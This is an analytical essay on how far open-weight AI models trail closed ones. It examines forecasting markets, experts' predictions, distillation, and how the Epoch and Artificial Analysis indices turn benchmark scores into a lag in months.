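Forecasting questions for 2026 and 2027 mostly use first place on a named leaderboard in place of "frontier". One question in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* is whether a model with public weights will top the text category of Arena, a leaderboard based on votes. Anyone can check the result, and there can be no dispute over the licence because the model only needs to have public weights.

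In *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026), the forecasting company FutureSearch estimates a 13% chance that an open-weight model will hold sole first place on a major combined leaderboard for at least 91 days of 2027, or a quarter of the year, with a tied day counting as half. It puts the chance of a brief lead at roughly 35–45%. These estimates imply that an open-weight model that reached the top would have about a one-in-three chance of staying there long enough. The median lead lasts around seven weeks, about half the time required.

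FutureSearch was doubtful because no open-weight model had ever held sole first place on such a leaderboard, and because the best one trailed by 51 to 60 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The second reason weakened in July 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Kimi K3 at 57, in third place behind two closed models, and Moonshot said it planned to publish the weights. An estimate made a few weeks after FutureSearch's might well have been higher.

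Whether an open-weight model ranks first depends on whether open models lag, but not on how long the lag is. A lag of one month and a lag of a year both give "no". The answer also depends partly on lucky timing, because an open-weight model can take the lead during a gap between closed releases and lose it a week later. The Metaculus question about 1 January had the same weakness, since it covered only a single day in each year.

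Another 2026 market used a fixed target, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Manifold's *Will we see an open source LLM model better than Opus 4.5* stood at 75% with six traders, and an open-weight model could satisfy it by beating Opus 4.5 in one major category of benchmarks where Opus led. On the tests chosen by Cloutier and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. The date of the match would have been worth forecasting, but a yes-or-no question with a distant deadline captures little of that timing.

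### Asking for the lag in months

A good question about the lag would have a different answer if the lag were two months than if it were ten. The GPQA market nearly met this standard while the test was hard, when a six-month lag meant a gap of about 15 points and a very short lag would have meant a gap of less than seven. After the test saturated, the answer was yes for either lag. The LeCun market and the compute question could not be used to distinguish the two lags at any time, and the leaderboard questions can be used to distinguish two lags only if one of them is zero.

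Manifold's *Will open-source AI remain at least one year behind proprietary AI?* runs to 2030 and has no written rule for measuring the one-year lag. Its premise comes from the blogger Scott Alexander. Traders put the probability at 75%. One trader objected that the premise was already false and that the gap had not exceeded eight months since mid-2023. By that trader's account, Llama 2 took eight months to match GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 405B took eight months to match GPT-4 Turbo, and R1 was about four and a half months behind.

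The objection holds better for 2025 than for 2023, because Llama 2 scored only 39.9 on the scale used by Cloutier and colleagues, little more than half of GPT-3.5 Turbo's score. But another trader read "one year" as a general direction, meaning that open and closed developers would not keep swapping places. The 75% is not a forecast of either outcome if some traders were betting on that and others on a literal twelve months.

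The best-designed question is Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Delay from the best "closed-source" model release*, which copies one by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. It takes the release date of the best open-weight model in 2027 and subtracts the release date of the earliest closed model that was at least as good, on average, across a diverse range of benchmarks. The result is the backward-looking lag on the day the open-weight model came out. The question counts a model as open if its weights are published, dates a closed model's release from when it reaches a broad audience, and doesn't rely on a single test that could saturate, but someone still has to choose the benchmarks.

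Traders expected a lag of 9.3 months. Their median was six months, but the average is higher because they gave a 26% chance to a lag of more than a year and 6% to more than two years. The market's background text may have raised the estimate. It describes a steady delay of about 24 months and includes the gap between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, but those models were released only 16 months apart. The gap is close to 24 months if measured from when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, which Cloutier and colleagues put 218 days before its release, but the market's rule does not count that time. Only two people had traded, so the 9.3-month estimate is little more than their opinion.

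## Predictions that the lag would widen or close

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argued that open models would fall far behind closed ones. The next month, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta's open models would soon lead the industry. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2 and writes the newsletter Interconnects, has since argued that open models will stay a fairly constant distance behind.

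None of the three gave a probability or a rule for deciding whether the prediction came true. But they all explained their reasoning, so we can check whether they were right about the causes as well as the outcome.

### Secret methods

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) traced AI progress to three sources. Developers were using about three times as much computing power for training each year, and better methods were reducing the computing power needed for a given result by about the same factor. Multiplied together, these two gains meant that the "effective compute" behind the best models was growing about tenfold a year. The third source was "unhobbling", meaning changes that bring out abilities a trained model already has, such as letting it reason step by step.

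Open models had kept up reasonably well because researchers used to publish most of their methods, but Aschenbrenner thought this was about to change. The leading labs had stopped publishing their advances, and they were running out of internet text to train on, so further progress would depend on new methods. He expected these to include reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, as AlphaGo did by playing millions of games of Go against itself. He wrote that "we should expect far more divergence ahead", including between closed and open models. He predicted that within a couple of years a few American labs would have an advantage worth "10x, 100x, or more".

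Much of this happened quickly. Three months later OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, and kept the details secret. The secrecy gained it little time, because DeepSeek developed its own method and published it with R1's weights 4.3 months after o1-preview came out. Aschenbrenner had written that teaching models to reason might take only "relatively small" improvements in method. Competitors can find such an improvement easy to copy once they know it works, even if it was hard to discover.

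*It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”*, a 2025 essay criticising such scenarios for leaving out open models, judged the prediction to be "not holding up well so far". *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of Aschenbrenner's predictions and called only one clearly wrong, that open models would fade.

This verdict depends partly on the starting date, since the same prediction made in January 2025 would look much better. Aschenbrenner wrote just before Llama 3.1 405B became the first open model to match GPT-4, 16 months after GPT-4's release, and the lag has been shorter ever since. But *How far behind are open models?* found that the lag was shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and then grew. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reported that it widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026.

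Aschenbrenner also allowed that the American lead would not last if the labs' secrets leaked, and he considered leaks the most likely way for China to stay competitive. OpenAI did accuse DeepSeek of extracting hidden reasoning from its models through its public service, which is a kind of leak, but he was mainly worried about spies and departing employees. He was largely right about secrecy and about the next important method, but wrong about how long keeping a method secret would hold others back.

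### An open model in first place

Zuckerberg published his essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* on the day Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. He expected Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry starting the following year. He mainly compared them to Linux, the free operating system that outside contributors improved until it overtook commercial rivals. Nine months earlier, LeCun had gone further, predicting that open models would become "unbeatable".

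The prediction failed. Llama 4 disappointed in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says Meta then moved away from openness, with reports that its next model would be closed. Meta returned to open models in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), Zuckerberg wrote that the goal should be for American open-source models "to be the best globally". An American model could meet that goal by beating the Chinese open models, without matching the best closed models.

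Zuckerberg's reasoning held up better than his prediction, though the companies that benefited were Chinese. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) describes Chinese labs building on one another's published work and sees immense benefits in this. But closed labs can read the same papers, so sharing speeds up open developers without necessarily bringing them closer to the frontier.

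Air Street Press' *State of AI Report 2024* (2024), an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, made a narrower prediction that came true. As Fortune (2024) reported that October, it predicted that an open-source alternative would surpass o1 across a range of benchmarks within the next 12 months. The review also said that the gap between open and closed models "appears to be no more" after Llama 3.1 405B, although o1 had just advanced the frontier again.

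The State of AI Report later judged this prediction correct. DeepSeek had released R1 just over three months after the prediction and reported higher scores for it than for o1 on two mathematics tests, AIME 2024 and MATH-500, and on the programming test SWE-bench Verified.

The score is fair, given the prediction's wording. But the target was fixed, R1's margins were all below one percentage point, and on SimpleBench and WeirdML R1 trailed even o1-preview. Of the 69 State of AI predictions graded so far, 33 were hits, so one more success is weak evidence of the forecasters' skill. The prediction was a single sentence with no reasoning to grade.

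### Perpetual catch-up

In February 2026 Lambert wrote that a lag of about six months was "holding steady". He thought that by far the most likely outcome was for the best open models to remain six to nine months behind the best closed ones.

Lambert would have predicted a growing lead for the top American companies, because they have far more computing power, buy more data and learn from more users. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he again called it surprising that the lead had not grown, especially since the second half of 2025. His forecast of a steady lag was therefore an extrapolation from the record, even though the advantages he listed suggested that the lag would widen.

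So far the extrapolation has done well. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its combined index and found a lag of six to seven months for hacking skills that October. yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months.

Lambert's range is wide enough, though, that the lag could grow by half, from six months to nine, and still fall within it. Ahmed (2026) warned in November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Ahmed presented this as a serious setback, but it would still be within Lambert's range.

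Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap moves in cycles, which a steady average may also hide. A closed lab finds something new and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. In their tests, open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, and between 4.8 and 6 months to match the first models that worked well as agents, carrying out long tasks with tools. If they are right, forecasts that the gap will widen look best just after a breakthrough, and forecasts that it will close look best about half a year later. They also claim that the catch-up time halves with each era, but there have been only three eras, and choosing different tests could easily change the dates.

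Lambert also thinks that closed models are more robust than open models with similar scores, coping better with unfamiliar tasks. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, mentions that open models handle long inputs less well and need restarting more often during agent work. This is partly one user's impression, but other evidence supports it. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their own set of tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks and only four to six on public ones.

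### A tenfold difference in compute

The difference in resources that surprised Lambert is large. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing power in 2025 was over ten times the combined spending of MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers of open-weight models. OpenAI's advantage was even larger.

Lambert suggests one reason why this did not produce a growing lead. Performance rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so what matters is the ratio between two developers and not the absolute difference. If both triple their compute every year, the absolute difference also triples, but the lag stays the same. As a rough approximation:

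lag in years = log₁₀(ratio of effective compute) ÷ powers of ten gained at the frontier per year

At Aschenbrenner's growth rate of one power of ten a year, a tenfold disadvantage means a lag of 12 months and a hundredfold disadvantage means 24. A measured lag of four months corresponds to a disadvantage of 2.2 times, and a lag of ten months to 6.8 times. This calculation leaves out unhobbling, which Aschenbrenner thought was about as important as the other two sources. If unhobbling added another half a power of ten a year, the 2.2 and 6.8 would rise to roughly 3 and 18.

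The claim that secret methods are worth 10x or more is hard to reconcile with recent measurements. Even a 10x advantage, combined with the tenfold difference in raw compute, would make a hundredfold difference and a lag of 16 to 24 months. The measured lags are much shorter, so open developers must be making up for much of their disadvantage somehow.

Epoch AI considers three ways that trailing labs might catch up with the leaders. First, they could invent better methods. DeepSeek has produced notable ones, but testing new ideas also takes a lot of compute, and the leaders can pay more for researchers. Second, they could copy the leaders' inventions. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months, and several labs followed o1 within months. But copying takes time, and the leaders can copy too. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use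 much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has evidently not removed their need for compute-heavy research. The third way is distillation, which Epoch considers the most promising because it helps the follower much more than the leader.

Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that the lag has stayed about the same because the ratio of total compute has too. This guess fits the record better than Aschenbrenner's account, but it is hard to verify. Total compute budgets are mostly secret, and the difference in training compute alone has grown.

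The compute ratio may soon change. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Epoch therefore thinks the lag is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and may widen. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening. Companies with closed models can also run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research, which could increase their lead even if the compute ratio stays the same.

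### How much distillation shortens the lag

Distillation, in the loose sense now common, means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek did this with its own R1 and several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI lists the results:

| Model | Weights used at each step | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
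| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The benefit of distillation evidently depends a lot on the skill. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 95% as high as R1 on MATH but only 69% as high on GPQA's science questions. Epoch estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score severalfold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH.

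There is less evidence on broader ability. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with one-sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of its training, so a factor of six is an upper limit on the savings from distillation. Epoch concludes that distillation probably reduces the compute needed severalfold, but not enough to fully make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

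Without unhobbling, the formula above equates a threefold saving with about six months and a sixfold saving with about nine. Distillation could then reduce a 12-month lag to between three and six months, which is close to what researchers measure on public tests. The agreement may be a coincidence, because every number here is rough and Epoch's examples mix savings in compute, data and model size.

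Distillation may also matter less now. In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully, and that the effect on DeepSeek's models would be negligible. He doubted that anyone could easily convert such figures into months of lag. Outputs from a stronger model sometimes make a model trained on them worse.

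The larger reason is that a model trained by reinforcement learning has to learn from its own attempts, so another model's answers can give it a start but cannot replace the main part of the training. Beren (2026) makes this argument in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, drawing on experience at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without any example reasoning to start from, and it worked, though it was less efficient and somewhat odd.

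Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, about five weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5. Lambert concludes in *How distillation is used today* that Fable 5 was probably not a teacher for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. If so, their developers got close to the frontier without training on the leading model's outputs, though they may well have used older closed models.

Distillation is widespread. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which describes increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' outputs. But distillation may still have only a modest effect. A better test would be whether the lag grows if American companies manage to stop it. Beren expects no great harm to Chinese progress, and Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary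 setback that would hurt independent labs more than big technology companies. If the lag instead grew by several months and stayed there, distillation would have been more important than they believe.

### Where the closed lead might grow

Lambert expects open developers to keep pace on established benchmarks, but he expects American closed labs to "clearly draw ahead" overall. Both can happen if the benchmarks don't cover the most valuable tasks. He thinks open models will stay closest in coding, because public code is plentiful and a computer can check whether a program works. In law, accounting and healthcare, useful training data is more often private, and answers are harder to judge.

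Falling prices for reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with a way of scoring the results, have helped open developers so far. Lambert says that the leading American labs pay enormous sums for new environments, and that the labs following them often buy these later at a steep discount. This would produce a lag even if the leading labs had no secret method, because followers can train for a new skill only once the price has fallen.

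Nobody sells data from a company's own users in the same way. Interconnects calls this the first clear technical area in which closed labs could dominate, since they can train on feedback from people who use their agents at work. Open-weight developers also lose some of this data because customers who run a published model privately need not send anything back. The argument is plausible, but the steady lag up to mid-2026 does not yet support it, and there are few good tests of professional work that would show a growing lead.

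Lambert also expected the lag to widen because Chinese open-weight labs would run into funding difficulties. He predicted that these would begin as early as late 2026 and affect the labs' models three to nine months later, which would mostly be in 2027.

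## Lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI finds that individual benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best open-weight and closed models score almost the same whatever the lag. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale, which covers models from early 2023 to 2026. On this scale, Epoch put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Both figures are short, partly because of how Epoch decides that an open-weight model has caught up and how it calculates the average.

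### One scale for many tests

The index uses ideas from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the calculation estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. A model gets a high score for doing well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. Because the two estimates depend on each other, a computer searches for the values that best fit all the results at once.

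*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, places capability and difficulty on the same scale. The formula linking them to a benchmark result is an S-shaped curve:

expected result = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply results on that benchmark rise with capability. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.2, a model at 130 should get 12% of the questions right, one at 140 should get 50%, one at 150 should get 88%, and one at 160 should get 98%. The gap in capability between 150 and 160 is the same as between 130 and 140, but the results differ by only 10 percentage points instead of 38. The formula therefore accounts for saturation, unlike a plain comparison of percentages.

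The index has to account for how difficult each test is. GPT-5 mini scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME but 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder mathematics problems. An open-weight model's 50% on the first test therefore can't be compared directly with a closed model's 20% on the second, but the index can compare the two models once other models have taken both tests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists the ability to compare models that have no tests in common as one of the index's main advantages.

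The index's units are arbitrary. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time. If that still holds, a gap of 8 points means the closed model can complete tasks about three times as long.

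Scores also change when Epoch adds new results and recalculates. OpenAI's o3 scored 144 in the October 2025 data and 147 in the May 2026 data. A published lag can therefore change a little even for older models.

### How Epoch decides that a model has caught up

For the later estimate, Epoch AI went through the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026 one day at a time. Each day's calculation had three steps:

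1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI score released by that day.
2. Find the latest date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than it.
3. Count the days since that date.

The average of the daily counts was four months. This is a backward-looking lag.

An ECI score is an estimate from a limited number of test results, and different results would have given a slightly different score. To measure this uncertainty, Epoch used a method called the bootstrap. It drew many random samples from its collection of results and recalculated every model's score from each one. Each sample was the same size as the original collection, but some results appeared several times and others not at all. An earlier model is "not significantly better" than an open-weight model, and the open-weight model has therefore caught up, if the open-weight model scores higher in at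 least 5% of the samples.

Epoch compares the two models within the same sample, which matters because much of the error in their scores is shared. The published interval for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, runs from 3.2 points below its score to 7.7 above. GPT-5's interval is almost the same, from 3.6 below to 7.6 above. When one of these scores is too low, the other probably is too. Checking only whether the intervals overlapped would have made far more models seem tied.

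Even so, 5% is a low bar, because an open-weight model can lose in 94% of the samples and still count as having caught up. The threshold is conventional for deciding whether a closed model was clearly better, but it is an odd way to define a match, because greater uncertainty shortens the measured lag. If Epoch gathered more test results, some ties would become clear leads for the closed model, and the measured lag would grow even though no model had changed.

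Epoch also reports that the average lag is six months instead of four if the open-weight model has to score higher than the closed model.

### Kimi K2.6

Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, has the highest score of any open-weight model in Epoch's May 2026 data. Zhipu's GLM-5.1, released two weeks earlier, may be the closest open-weight rival with a score of 149.94, but Epoch's table doesn't record whether its weights are public. The table below compares Kimi K2.6 with the closed models that set records with scores close to its own, and with the top-scoring model just after its release.

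| Model | Release | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.19 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.89 |
| **Kimi K2.6 (open-weight)** | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 159.35 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to pass Kimi K2.6's level, and it came out 153 days earlier, so Kimi K2.6's backward-looking lag on release day was 5.0 months. The forward-looking lag for GPT-5 is longer, at 8.4 months, because no open-weight model clearly beat its score until Kimi K2.6. GLM-5.1 fell only 0.06 points short, a negligible difference on this scale, and if it counts as a match, the lag is 8.0 months. The two lags differ so much because OpenAI's best score barely rose between August and November, so an open-weight model that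 slightly beat GPT-5 was also level with the frontier three months after GPT-5's release.

The lag also depends on which score differences count as ties. Kimi K2.6 scored 1.9 points less than Gemini 3 Pro. If that is a tie, the lag is 4.3 months, measured from GPT-5.2 Pro's release. If the 2.6-point difference between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.2 Pro is also a tie, the lag is 2.4 months, measured from February. Epoch's table gives an interval for each model but not the paired comparisons needed to tell which of these lags its rule produced.

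On 20 April the best closed model was GPT-5.4 Pro with 157.73, which put Kimi K2.6 6.1 points behind. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the score gap grew to 7.8 points. The release did not change the lag in months, which grew only as time passed and had reached 6.3 months on point scores by 28 May.

### What the ties are worth

The published scores are enough to recalculate the whole 2026 average under the strict rule, but not to reproduce the bootstrap test. A fixed tolerance is a reasonable substitute for the test. In the last column below, an open-weight model counts as level with any closed model that leads it by no more than 2.5 points.

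| Period in 2026 | Best open-weight model | Average lag, no ties | Average lag, 2.5-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–26 January | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.46) | 9.0 months | 5.2 months |
| 27 January–19 April | Kimi K2.5 (148.22) | 7.0 months | 3.6 months |
| 20 April–28 May | Kimi K2.6 (151.60) | 5.7 months | 4.9 months |
| Whole period | | 7.0 months | 4.3 months |

Including GLM-5.1 for its two weeks in April would change neither average. With a tolerance of 3 points, the overall figure falls to 3.8 months. Epoch's four-month figure therefore amounts to treating leads of up to about 2.5 or 3 points as ties. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, closed models gain that much in a little over two months, which is consistent with the two-month difference between Epoch's figures.

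The strict average in the table is seven months, though, while Epoch reports six. The reason isn't clear, but Epoch may have used slightly different scores or release dates. Even with one index and one rule, any lag figure is uncertain by about a month.

The score gap is easier to reproduce because it doesn't depend on what counts as a match. Epoch reports an average gap of 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11, and recalculating it from the published scores gives 8.1. This is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released eight and a half months apart.

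### How a year became three months

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of the lag, which covers January 2023 to October 2025, is 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch reports it as three months. Yet Epoch's 2024 report, published nearly two years into that period, found a lag of about a year.

GPT-4 is the best test of whether the two studies disagree. Its March 2023 version scores about 126, with an unusually wide interval of 121.5 to 134.0 in the May 2026 data. The open-weight DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, scored 125. Epoch treated this as a statistical tie and counted GPT-4 as matched after about 14 months. Without ties, the first open model to match it was Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, after 16 months. The 2024 report gives the same model and the same lag, so the studies agree about GPT-4. Counting ties shortened the lag by only two or three months.

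Most of the difference comes from averaging. Epoch later used a day-by-day method, but in October it compared the dates at which models reached each score. On a chart with one rising line for the best model of any kind and another for the best open-weight model, this lag is the horizontal distance between the lines. Epoch averaged the lag over all the scores where it could be measured, giving each point on the scale equal weight regardless of how many months the frontier had spent there.

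The average gives very little weight to GPT-4's long period at the frontier, because the frontier rose by only about 3 points in the 14 months after GPT-4's release. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, the frontier rose by more than 6 points in a day. That gain counts for twice as much in the average as the gain from the GPT-4 period, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1 had matched all of it by January 2025, about four months later.

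As a rough check on Epoch's result, the October scores give an average lag of about 3.5 months over the levels above GPT-4's score, not counting ties. GPT-4 was also the first model in the data to reach the 15 points just below its own score, because the best earlier model, Meta's first Llama, scored 111. Including those 15 points raises the average to 6.4 months. Epoch's result is very close to 3.5 months, so the lag behind GPT-4 itself probably contributed almost nothing to it. The agreement may be partly luck, since Epoch did count ties.

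Averaging over days would also have given a longer lag. With the May 2026 scores and no ties, the average from GPT-4's release to the end of October 2025 is 6.2 months. More than half of those days came before Llama 3.1 405B was released, when the best open-weight model was behind GPT-4, so the lag grew by a day every day.

A daily average is much more sensitive to ties when the frontier is flat. When DeepSeek-V2 came out, its lag was 13.8 months if GPT-4 was still ahead of it. If the two were tied, the count starts at the next model to raise the record, which in the May 2026 data was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024. The lag then falls to 2.7 months. Which lag applies depends on a difference of 1.6 points, on a scale where GPT-4's own interval is 12 points wide.

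The one-year and three-month figures can both be right. Someone who wanted an open-weight replacement for GPT-4 in 2023 had to wait well over a year, but for most levels of ability that the frontier passed between 2023 and 2025, open-weight models caught up within a few months. The three-month figure is a poor guide to how long a big advance will stay closed, because it gives the least weight to big advances followed by slow periods.

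### Whether the lag has grown

The rise from three months to four in Epoch's estimates is weak evidence that the lag is growing. The October figure was actually 3.5 months, its uncertainty interval extends past five months, and the two estimates average over different things.

A fairer comparison applies one rule to one set of scores. For each open-weight model that set a record among open models, an independent recalculation posted in June 2026 counted the months since a closed model had first reached the same score. The table applies that rule to Epoch's May 2026 scores. It starts with Llama 3.1 405B and omits GLM-5.1 and two smaller gains in late 2024.

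| Open-weight model | Release | ECI score | First closed model above it | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 months |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | o1-preview | 3.4 months |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.9 | o1 | 1.1 months |
| DeepSeek R1 (May version) | May 2025 | 142.2 | o1 | 5.3 months |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 145.8 | o3 | 3.3 months |
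| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3 | 7.5 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 months |

The last three lags are all longer than four of the first five. Epoch notes that the gap sometimes closed completely, which supports the low points in the table. It rated Llama 3.1 405B on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model until o1-mini came out in September 2024. Nothing similar has happened since R1.

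Daily averages also show a longer lag in 2026. Without ties, the lag averaged 4.0 months from Llama 3.1 405B's release to the end of October 2025, and 7.0 months in the first part of 2026. With the 2.5-point tolerance, the averages were 2.1 and 4.3 months. The lag on this index therefore seems to have grown by two or three months with either treatment of ties, more than Epoch's two headline figures suggest.

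The rise in the lag is uncertain because it rests on only eight releases, and a single strong open-weight model in November 2025 would have removed much of it. The rise also almost disappears if the earlier period begins with GPT-4 instead of Llama 3.1 405B, which makes that period's average lag 6.2 months. Since 2023, the lag seems to have been long behind GPT-4, short from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and somewhere in between after that.

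### Why the figure may be too low

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may understate the lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones, and unreleased closed models have no score. Epoch's intervals account for neither problem, because they come from resampling the same public results. A single scale can also hide longer lags in particular skills, such as hacking.

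Missing scores can also make the lag look too long. In October 2025 Epoch warned that the latest gap probably looked larger than it was, because Epoch did not yet have enough results for open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which it expected to beat DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1. The gap did turn out to be smaller, but not because of gpt-oss-120b, which scores 140.8 in the May 2026 data, a little below R1's 142.2. The missing model was Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking, which was released in July 2025 and scores 145.8.

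The same thing may have happened in the spring of 2026. DeepSeek released V4 Pro with open weights on 24 April, four days after Kimi K2.6, but it had no ECI score when Epoch published its estimate. To shorten the strict lag, V4 Pro would have to score above Gemini 3 Pro's 153.45, which is almost 2 points higher than Kimi K2.6's score. Even then, it could affect only the last five weeks of a five-month average. If it had matched GPT-5.2 Pro, for example, the strict average would have fallen by less than three weeks.

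## Lag on the Artificial Analysis index and on Arena

DeepSeek V4 Pro had no ECI score in the spring of 2026, but it did have a score on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. On that index, V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind closed models. Sixteen months earlier, the lag had been almost ten months. If the lag had kept falling at that rate, open-weight models would have caught up by about September 2026.

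### How an index score becomes a lag

Version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on nine tests. They included GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (a broad collection of very hard questions), Terminal-Bench (tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer), office work, physics problems and questions about long documents.

Artificial Analysis often changes the tests in its index. In September 2026 it dropped GPQA Diamond because models had saturated it, and added harder tests of office work and document reading (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A model's score can therefore fall without any change to the model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on 1 September (24/7 Wall St., *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index*, 2026) but 53 by 23 October (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

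A history of the lag has to take all its scores from one version of the index. In June 2026 Yaroslav Bulatov, who posts as yaroslavvb, used version 4.1 for old and new models alike. Of 324 open models, 23 scored higher than every earlier open model. For each of the 23, Bulatov found the earliest closed model that scored at least as high and counted the months between the two releases.

| Open-weight model | Release | Earliest closed model at that level | Lag |
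|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 9.8 months (the longest) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months (the shortest) |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months (the latest) |

These lags are backward-looking and measured on release day. Near-ties don't count as matches here, though they do under Epoch's rule. When GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 with a score of 51, it was still well short of the leader, Claude Fable 5, which had 60.

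The 9.8-month lag for DeepSeek V3 may be too long. On the ECI, the same model was 3.4 months behind, and Cloutier and colleagues scored it just below GPT-4o, which was seven and a half months old. The difference is likely due in part to version 4.1 of the index, whose tests were far too hard for early models. yaroslavvb warns that models from 2023 all score low and that their order is noisy, and left out one small model, Solar Mini, because the index ranked it above models that were clearly stronger at the time. Claude 3 Opus came out in March 2024, so its score probably has some of the same problem. The pairing rule makes this worse because it uses the earliest closed model at a given level, so one old closed model with a high score due to luck can lengthen the lag of every open model that scores below it.

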